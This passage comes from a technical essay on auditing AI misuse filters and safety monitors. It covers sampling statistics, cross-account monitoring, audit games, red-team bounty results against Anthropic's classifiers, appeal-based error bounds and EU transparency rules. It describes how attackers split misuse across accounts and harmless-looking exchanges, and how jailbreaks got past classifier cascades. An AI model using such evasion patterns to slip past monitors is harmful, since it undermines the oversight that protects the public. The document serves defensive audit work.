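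Random sampling is still useful for auditing traffic that has already passed the filter, provided that the reviewers can recognize the harm in what they read. An operator that repeats the audit each month will learn of a large increase in misses after it has happened.

### Harm spread over many exchanges or accounts

Misuse spread over several harmless exchanges, like the five-conversation project described earlier, also happens in practice. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, and the models helped because each request was ordinary. An audit that judges each exchange separately would report no misses here, even if reviewers read the entire log.

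*Magnet* (2026) attributes this failure to safeguards that judge each session separately. It proposes that developers track what a user has got the system to produce over time, without trying to infer the user's intentions. An auditor can similarly sample accounts at random. Reviewers read everything each account received over a fixed period, such as a month, and decide what someone could do with all of it together.

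The rule of three applies to accounts as well. If reviewers examine 3,000 random accounts and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that at most about one account in 1,000 is misusing the system. For an operator with ten million accounts, that could still mean about 10,000 accounts. At 200 exchanges per account, the sample contains 600,000 exchanges, so a model would probably have to read them first and summarise them for experts.

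Those 600,000 exchanges are worth much less than a random sample of the same size for estimating the rate of misses in single exchanges, because exchanges from one account tend to be alike. The equivalent number of independent exchanges is roughly

exchanges read / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of exchanges per account and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for complete resemblance. With m at 200 and ρ at only 0.05, the 600,000 exchanges are equivalent to about 55,000. An operator that wants both estimates should draw two separate samples.

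The auditor could instead draw exchanges at random and then open the account behind each one. An account with k exchanges then has a chance of selection of

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

where π is the chance of drawing any one exchange. If π is one in 1,000, an account with ten exchanges has a 1% chance and an account with 1,000 has a 63% chance. This puts more of the reviewers' time into persistent users, who are the ones OpenAI worries about most. The auditor has to weight each account by one divided by its chance of selection, or the results will describe heavy users and not accounts in general.

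Attackers can also divide a project among several accounts. If an attacker uses 20 accounts and the auditor samples 1% of all accounts, the sample has an 18% chance of including at least one of the 20 but only a 1.7% chance of including two or more, so reviewers will almost never see two pieces of the project together.

Reviewers need a way to get from one account to the others, such as shared payment details or very similar requests. If drawing any of the 20 accounts leads reviewers to the whole group, the group has an 18% chance of selection, so each group they find stands for about 5.5 groups. This works only if the operator can link the accounts reliably, because unlinked accounts will look like separate, harmless users.

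Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests from different accounts by similarity of content. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, the monitor sends the worst of it to a language model to judge together. In a simulation of cyberattacks with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged conversations one at a time. Both monitors wrongly refused about 1.47% of harmless conversations.

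That error rate would mean 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations, about 29 times the total that Anthropic's cascade flagged per million queries in its shadow deployment. It is less of a problem in an audit, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't lead to a refusal. The simulation probably overstates how well the monitor would work on real traffic. The monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns when there were only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, so recall falls as harmless traffic grows, and real traffic contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

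OpenAI tested its account-level enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. All the active red-teamers ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the process works on people who probe constantly, but it is weaker evidence about someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

OpenAI also considered whether users could combine harmless information across sessions, and judged the risk low because novices had gained no significant benefit from ChatGPT agent in a test. But the test consisted of 60-minute quizzes, which are too short to show what somebody could put together over the weeks or months of misuse that OpenAI's threat model describes.

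### When the attacker knows the inspection rule

Attackers may learn how an operator chooses which accounts to inspect, so the selection rule should still work when it is public. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem using a hospital that checks whether its staff have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of inspecting each target. An employee who knows these probabilities, but not which target the hospital will inspect, then chooses the most attractive target.

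Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse a similar game for people who make false claims to get benefits or credit. In their model, the expected gain from cheating is

gain − (inspection probability × penalty)

and cheaters gather wherever this is highest. Suppose attackers can misuse a model through two kinds of request, one worth 4 to them and the other worth 10, and that the penalty is 20 for either. If the operator inspects 25% of each kind, the expected gains are −1 and 5, so every attacker chooses the more valuable kind. If it inspects 10% of the less valuable kind and 40% of the other, both expected gains are 2. With equal traffic of each kind, this takes the same number of inspections and leaves the attackers with less. To remove the gain completely, the operator would have to inspect 20% and 50%.

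Das and colleagues also considered operators who see everyone's claims before setting the inspection rates. Seeing the claims first gives operators no advantage under the paper's assumptions, one of which is that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. That assumption may not hold for a filter if one attacker controls thousands of accounts.

The bigger obstacle to using these models is that the penalty may be too weak. The models assume that inspection can deter misuse, and Das and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody would cheat if inspection were certain. But a banned user may open another account, and a ban doesn't take back an answer the user has already received. If reviewers inspect one exchange in 1,000, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times the gain from a single exchange to deter anyone. Random inspection therefore deters people who sell access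 to jailbroken accounts, and have a business to lose, more than it deters someone who needs one answer.

### Anthropic's red-teaming results

Unlike an audit of traffic, red-teaming can find attacks that no user has tried yet. Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack four of Anthropic's filter systems, offering maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. The red-teamers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

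The researchers reported vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table adds exact 95% intervals, calculated as if the finds followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
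| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The method is the same as for the exact binomial interval in the last section. For 13 finds, the limits are 6.9 and 22.2, and dividing both by 695 gives the limits on the rate per thousand queries.

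All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the systems directly. The newest system received only 22% of the queries sent to the oldest and newest combined. If the two were equally easy to break, the newest would have at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 25% for the separate classifiers and the whole-exchange classifier. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a difference from the oldest that large only about 4.5% of the time. That is some evidence of improvement, though the systems were grouped after the results were known.

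### Why the attempts are not independent trials

Even these calculations are too favorable, because a red-teamer's queries are not independent attempts with the same chance of success. Red-teamers learn from each result and change the next query, so hundreds of queries may test a single idea, and someone who finds one way through may quickly find a variation. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system, averaging one query every 32 seconds. At that pace, many queries were probably small variations or came from a script.

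Software testers have a similar problem. *STADS* (2018) compares searching for faults in a program to searching for new species, and uses methods from ecology to estimate what remains undiscovered. Its estimates suffer from "adaptive sampling bias" when the testing program changes its strategy in response to what it finds. The bias was largest early in a test and shrank as discoveries slowed. Human red-teamers also change their strategy in response to what they find, and bounties encourage them to do so.

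Hours of work might be a better unit than queries, but they don't show a clear improvement here either. Serious vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the newest system took 30. The first find did take longest in the newest system.

Anthropic's query count also depends on the filter. It included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This threshold would also exclude a skilled attacker whose queries rarely triggered the classifier.

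For the two newest systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with the marking criteria, and raised the rewards for universal attacks but cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. These changes could have made serious vulnerabilities easier or harder to find, so a difference in rates may come from the test rather than the filter.

Failing to find a jailbreak is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade and drew answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its estimates of remaining risk to attackers whose resources are similar to or fewer than the tester's.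 Reports of red-teaming results should include the same condition.

The counts from OpenAI's red-teaming of ChatGPT agent are just as hard to turn into rates. Its specialists submitted 179 sets of conversations, and 16 scored above OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. That is 9%, but the specialists chose what to submit, so it doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests that get through. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. OpenAI patched all seven, but neither this count nor the specialists' shows how many vulnerabilities remained.

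### Keeping red-team finds out of the traffic estimate

An auditor can't add misses found by red-teamers to those found in a random sample when estimating the total, because red-teamers went looking for theirs, and those misses don't represent other exchanges in the traffic. In the invented audit of Anthropic's cascade, reviewers found one miss in a random sample of 20,000 exchanges accepted at stage one, which represented about 47 among all 945,000. Adding 13 red-team finds to the sample would raise the estimate to about 660, but that number would be meaningless.

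The traffic estimate should also exclude red-teamers' queries. If red-teamers work on the live system, the operator should tag their accounts and put their exchanges in a separate stratum. Otherwise, a busy month of red-teaming could look like a surge in attacks.

A jailbreak found by a red team can still improve the traffic estimate if the operator searches the log for real uses of it. Suppose the search covers all the exchanges accepted at stage one, and experts confirm 12 misses among the matches. These 12 go into a separate stratum, where each counts once because the search covered every accepted exchange. The operator then uses the random sample to estimate only the misses that the search didn't match. If the one miss in the sample is not a match, the estimated total is 12 + 47, or 59. If it is a match, the operator has already counted it, so the estimate is 12, and the rule of three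 gives an upper bound of about 140 more among the other exchanges.

The red-team result should appear beside this estimate, along with the number of finds, the hours spent, the attackers' skill and access, and the rewards offered. It should also describe any bugs in the surrounding software, since Cunningham and colleagues found that these could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound. Rerunning the classifier on saved conversations would not by itself reveal such a bug, because the rerun may flag an exchange that the live system never checked properly. An auditor would find the bug by comparing the rerun's verdict with the logged decision.

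## Appeals, user reports and published accuracy figures

Operators also learn about some errors from complaints, without drawing a sample. A blocked user may appeal and win, or someone may report a harmful answer that the filter let through. Complaints are a selective sample of errors, but Agarwal and colleagues at Meta show that operators can still use complaints to set a minimum for each kind of error. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not try the method on any platform's records.

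### Minimums from appeals and reports

An operator that reverses a rejection on appeal concedes that the rejection was wrong. This gives

wrongful rejections ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

where ε is the share of reversals that did not correct a real error, for example because the operator granted the appeal out of goodwill. The inequality holds whoever appeals. If only the most persistent users bother, the count of reversals falls further below the number of wrongful rejections, but it can't rise above it.

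In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts and has promised that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, which allows 30,000 errors. It then reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless at least 17,000 of those reversals, or 36.2%, were not real errors. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even share so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

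The platform doesn't have to wait for the last appeal, because the count passes 30,000 once 64% of the 47,000 reversals have come in. If there were going to be 150,000 reversals, the count would pass 30,000 after 20% of them.

Confirmed reports of harmful content work the same way. They set a minimum for misses, and so a maximum for recall:

recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ) × C)

Here T is the number of correct rejections, C the number of misses confirmed after a report, and δ the share of those confirmations that were mistaken. Nobody knows T exactly, but it can't exceed the total number of rejections. With a million rejections and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, if none of the confirmations were mistaken. Subtracting the 47,000 reversals from T lowers the maximum to 87.2%. A platform that had promised 95% recall would have missed that target unless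 at least about 62% of the confirmations were mistaken.

Using an audit's best estimate of T instead of an upper limit can give a false maximum for recall. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and confirms all five of its misses. Its recall is 100 / 105, or 95.2%. If an audit estimates precision at 95%, T becomes 95 and the calculated maximum is 95 / 100, or 95.0%, which is below the true recall.

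### When the counts can be trusted

The auditor has to match each reversal to one rejection from the period under study and count it once, under the date of the rejection rather than the reversal. Otherwise, if a filter rejected far more in May than in June, May rejections reversed on appeal in June could make June's error rate look much too high.

The second reviewer also has to apply the same policy to the same evidence as the filter did, as in a sampled audit. Suppose a filter blocks a question about nerve agents, and the user appeals with proof that she is a toxicologist. The operator may be right to unblock the question, but the reversal doesn't show that the filter made a mistake, because the filter didn't have that proof.

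The recall limit also requires T to include harmful cases stopped by any safeguard the audit covers. If an operator filters text and uploaded files separately, but counts rejections from only one filter and misses from both, the calculated maximum will be too low.

Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely reason for an apparent breach, so they would check the records before blaming the filter. For example, a table of restored posts might mix successful appeals with posts the platform restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. Such a mismatch is still a real problem, because it means the platform can't say which decisions its published precision figure covers.

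### Why a quiet record proves nothing

A low count of reversals can mean that the filter makes few mistakes, that few people appeal, or that the operator rejects most appeals. An operator could halve the count by granting half as many appeals, even if the filter made just as many mistakes as before.

Sometimes the check can't find a breach. If users can appeal only 2% of rejections and the target allows 3% to be wrong, the reversals will never exceed the target, even if every rejection was a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues want such a result reported as "uninformative", separately from cases where the check could have found a breach but didn't. They would set the dividing line between the two before anyone extracts the data.

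A drop in the number of rejections can also cause a false alarm. With a recall target of 95%, confirmed misses above about 5.3% of rejections indicate a breach. If a filter triggered 85% less often, as Anthropic claimed for Claude Opus 5, and the number of confirmed misses stayed the same, the ratio would rise almost sevenfold, even though the filter let through no more harmful cases than before. The auditor therefore has to check the number of rejections as well as the ratio, and find out whether the policy changed.

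### Comparing reversals with the audit's own limit

Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that compares an operator's appeals log with its sampled audit, but they concluded that it can't detect a bad filter. The audit gives an upper limit on the number of wrongful rejections, and the check raises an alarm if reversals on appeal exceed that limit.

Reversals that correct real errors can't outnumber the wrongful rejections. If the number of such reversals exceeds the audit's upper limit for wrongful rejections, the true number must exceed that limit too. A correctly calculated one-sided 97.5% upper limit falls below the true number at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the filter is.

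Some invented figures show what happens as a filter gets worse:

| | Wrongful rejections | Audit's upper limit | Reversals | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 23,000 | 12,000 | No |
| After | 60,000 | 65,000 | 36,000 | No |

The errors have tripled, but the audit has correctly measured the increase, and its limit has risen with them. An alarm would point to a fault in the measurement, such as a biased sample or an appeals log that covers the wrong decisions, but it would not show how good the filter is. To judge that, the operator has to compare the reversals with a target set in advance.

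Comparing reversals with the audit's best estimate instead of its upper limit would restore some ability to detect a bad filter. But when the two true numbers are equal, that comparison raises a false alarm about half the time.

### How far this carries over to AI assistants

Social media users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. These totals combine many companies, so they can't show whether any one company met a target.

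AI assistants offer fewer chances to appeal. In its Digital Services Act report for 2024, OpenAI describes appeals by users whose accounts it terminated. Someone who has a single request blocked will probably reword it or give up. Anthropic could count reversals if the notice that Claude Fable 5's users already receive included a link for contesting the decision.

That count would still be a weak test of a filter aimed at rare harm, because most of the filter's rejections may be wrong. In the first section's invented cascade, 420 of 500 rejections were wrong. If the developer had promised a precision of at least 20%, the promise would allow up to 400 of the 500 to be wrong. The filter exceeds that limit, but appeals would reveal this only if more than 400 of the 420 wrongly blocked requests were successfully appealed. By contrast, if a social media platform allows 3% of its removals to be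 wrong and the true figure is 15%, reversing just over a fifth of the wrongful removals would show that the platform had exceeded its limit.

Misses are even harder to count, because people who get help with a weapon don't report it. Reports come from outside researchers, journalists and the developer's own investigators. Suppose they find two of the 20 misses in the invented cascade. If all 500 rejections are used for T, the maximum recall is 500 / 502, or 99.6%, while the true recall is 80%. Even if all 20 misses were found, the maximum would fall only to 96%. Reviewers can lower the maximum by reading the rejections. If they find that only 80 were harmful, the maximum is 97.6% with two confirmed misses, and it reaches the true 80% once all 20 are confirmed.

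Reports are more useful when the harm falls on the user or on someone who can see the conversation, such as a parent, but they count only if the operator deals with them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes how its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent reports through OpenAI's form for European users. Twenty reports from one campaign group are a small test, but an operator that leaves reports unexamined will confirm few misses, so its recall will appear high.

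### What European law makes companies publish

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", but it doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall partly on fundamental rights grounds. A wrongful removal restricts somebody's freedom of expression, while a miss may leave discriminatory content online, and a single accuracy figure hides the balance between these two errors. They point out that publishing all four counts (correct and incorrect removals and acceptances) would let readers calculate any measure they liked.

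The reporting template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which companies must fill in for each moderation system, such as each classifier. They must also explain the indicators they chose and keep their reports public for at least five years. Very large platforms must break the figures down by official EU language.

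The instructions ask for recall "for automatically removed content", which is an odd phrase, because recall depends on the harmful content that nobody removed. A company could sample its accepted content to estimate the misses, but Agarwal and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the template settles what data the indicators should come from. The text allows a company to use any of the following:

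- **A reviewed sample.** This is the most expensive basis, and appeals can provide an independent check on it.
- **Complaint outcomes.** A platform that reverses 47,000 of a million removals could report an accuracy of 95.3%. If it granted half as many appeals, the figure would rise to nearly 97.7%.
- **A description in words.** This contains no number to check.

The Act also doesn't require companies to set accuracy targets in advance, though they must disclose how accurate their systems turned out to be. Without a target, 47,000 reversals in a million removals don't breach any limit the company has committed to.

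Early reports in the new format suggest that even the simpler numbers need checking. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the roughly 630 million records they had filed in a public database of individual moderation actions. All eight had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data. X took a median of 31 days to submit a record. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

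### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI already publishes reports under the Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier, as a very large online search engine. The tier covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year, undergo independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers.

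It isn't clear how much of this will apply to the model's safety filters. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the new duties begin in January 2027 and clearly apply to the search function. They think there is a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment as a related system, but the Commission hasn't decided.

The Act's reporting rules also fit chatbots poorly. The template's section on moderation at a company's own initiative covers restrictions on information that users provide. Because the model writes the answers, a company could argue that a blocked answer doesn't belong in the count. The duty to report accuracy by language may not apply to ChatGPT either, because the Act imposes it on very large platforms and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine.

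OpenAI's 2024 report gives little information about the accuracy of its moderation model. It says a new version improved by 42% on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's performance over all possible thresholds. If the 42% is a relative gain, the score could have risen from 0.30 to 0.43 or from 0.60 to 0.85, and neither would give the precision or recall at the threshold in use. The report also says that human raters periodically review the systems' outputs, which could provide the missing error rates, but it doesn't include the results of those reviews.

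OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no error rates and refers readers to accompanying spreadsheets for its data. It explains that OpenAI counts two actions when it removes a piece of content and also closes the user's account, and that it classifies warnings to users as suspensions. An auditor who divided successful appeals by the total number of actions could underestimate the error rate, because one mistaken judgment can add two or more actions to the denominator.

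Rules written for AI developers are less specific about filters. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mentions filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard for the most capable models, but it doesn't require developers to publish a filter's precision or recall. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, doesn't require this either, although it makes large developers publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

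Developers' voluntary disclosures are more informative in some ways, since they include OpenAI's test-set precision and recall for ChatGPT agent's filter and the share of live traffic that Anthropic's cascade flagged. But neither company published a target that outsiders could compare with later results.

### When the operator audits itself

In a self-audit, the operator chooses the sample size, confidence level, period and category boundaries, and decides which appeals to grant. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these choices affect whether the audit finds a problem, and that the operator benefits from making them poorly.

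Sample size is the simplest example. Suppose a target allows at most 3% of rejections to be wrong, and the true share is 4%. If reviewers read 10,000 rejections and find 400 wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 4.4%, which is entirely above the target. If they read only 500 and find 20 wrong, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.1%. Because that range includes 3%, the operator can say that the audit found no breach.

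Changing the burden of proof would remove this incentive. If the filter passes only when the upper end of the interval is below 3%, neither sample is enough for a pass, and an operator with a good filter has a reason to pay for a larger one. The clean-sample tests described earlier work the same way.

Agarwal and colleagues want someone outside the company to set the rules before the audit begins. One objection they discuss to requiring a public target is that a company that risks embarrassment will choose an easy one, so they suggest making it publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. The company could also keep the target but redefine the category to exclude difficult cases, so the definition has to be fixed and published too. They don't want regulators to prescribe a single way of measuring accuracy, because a mistaken method would then bind everyone.

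### Results by language or group

A filter can look good overall while making most of its mistakes on one group of users. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, looked for uneven errors of this kind in MTikGuard, a published classifier that screens TikTok videos for content unsuitable for children. MTikGuard processes a video's images together with text taken from speech and from the screen. They rebuilt the system from its description and public data, then ran it on 790 test clips.

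They first compared the final decisions. A wrongful flag can happen only on a harmless clip, and just 200 of the 790 were harmless:

| Language | Harmless clips | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0% to 15.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4% to 20.3% |
| Not identified | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7% to 44.8% |

The rate for clips with no identified language is almost twice the rate for English, but the comparison rests on 58 clips and the difference could easily be due to chance. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that a test this small had only about an 11% chance of detecting the gap, so the result does not show that the classifier treats the groups equally.

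The researchers found clearer evidence earlier in the system, where they could use all 790 clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's text, and its software splits Vietnamese into more pieces per character than English. The classifier read 57% of the text in the typical Vietnamese clip, compared with 76% in the typical English one. The difference was narrowly statistically significant. The researchers did not show that it changed any decision, which would require retraining the classifier with a higher limit.

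An auditor of a cascade could similarly record how much of each exchange every stage received, broken down by language. This takes little work because it needs no reviewers, and it may reveal faults that a sample of decisions is too small to catch.

Estimating error rates by language still takes a lot of traffic. The invented cascade wrongly rejects 420 exchanges in a million. If 10,000 of the million are in Vietnamese, about four of those would be wrongly rejected at the average rate. Chance alone would produce eight or more about 6% of the time, so finding eight would be only weak evidence that Vietnamese speakers face twice the usual rate. With ten times the traffic, the auditor would expect about 42 wrongful rejections at the average rate and 84 at twice that rate, a difference chance could hardly explain. Misses are so much rarer that the auditor would probably have to combine several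 months of samples or use seeded cases in each language.

Appeals don't solve this problem. Some groups appeal less than others, so fewer of the errors made against them are recorded. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting how many rejections were open to appeal, and warn that their method can't establish whether a filter is fair.

### Why retraining uses up the audit cases

An operator should use the misses found in an audit as training examples to improve the filter, but it can't then use the same cases to measure the improvement.

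In the invented audit of Anthropic's cascade, reviewers found 11 misses among the accepted exchanges they read. Weighted for sampling, these represented 156 misses in the traffic, so estimated recall was 200 / 356, or 56%. If the operator retrained the filter on the 11 cases and it then caught all of them in the same sample, the estimate would rise to 100%. On new traffic, the retrained filter might catch only a quarter of the harmful exchanges that the old one would have missed, for a recall of 239 / 356, or 67%. The 100% estimate would be too high because the 11 cases stood for many others that the operator never saw, and they stopped being representative once the filter was trained on them.

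The same thing happens more slowly if nobody trains on the cases but the operator uses them to choose between filters. Suppose ten versions all have a true recall of 80%, and the operator tests each on the same 100 harmful cases. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 86%. The operator would pick that version and overestimate its recall by about six percentage points on average. In practice, versions of one filter make many of the same errors, so the overestimate is smaller.

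An operator can avoid both problems by repairing the filter with last month's cases and measuring it with a fresh random sample. If labeling a fresh sample is too expensive, the operator can split a single sample at random before anyone sees the results, use one half for training and withhold the other for measurement. Each case in the withheld half then needs twice its original weight.

The operator has to keep related cases together when dividing the sample. Attackers reuse variants of a jailbreak, so if one variant goes into training and another into the sealed half, the filter will seem better at handling new attacks than it is. The effect can be large, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' probe when the same photographs appeared in both the training and test data.

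The original audit remains valid for the old filter, whatever the operator later does with the cases. The counts of reversals and confirmed misses also remain valid, as long as each one is recorded under the filter version that made the decision.

### What a checkable audit report contains

Agarwal and colleagues list the minimum that a company should publish if outsiders are to check its accuracy claims. Combined with the needs of a sampled audit, the list comes to roughly this:

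- the product, languages, policy areas and dates covered, with the versions of the filter and policy in force
- the number of cases that took each route through the cascade, including cases where a stage crashed
- the number of cases sampled from each stratum, their inclusion probabilities and the number of errors found
- who the reviewers were, what they could see, how they settled disagreements and how many seeded cases they recognised
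- precision and recall with their intervals, for the whole system and for each language or group, and the number of cases behind each figure
- the misses at each stage of the cascade
- the number of rejections open to appeal, the reversals and confirmed misses among that period's decisions, and the break-even shares for any breach
- the target, the date the operator set it, and whether it applies to this period or to a long-run average
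- red-team results, kept apart from the traffic estimates
- which audit cases the operator has used for training or for choosing between filters
- every check planned in advance, including those that found nothing and those that could not have found anything

A reader with these numbers can recalculate the estimates without seeing any private conversations. Some of the detail could help attackers, though. If a report shows that recall is lowest for chemistry questions in a particular language, attackers will know to try those first. An operator could give the detailed figures to an independent auditor or a regulator and publish broader groupings, as long as it says that it has done so.
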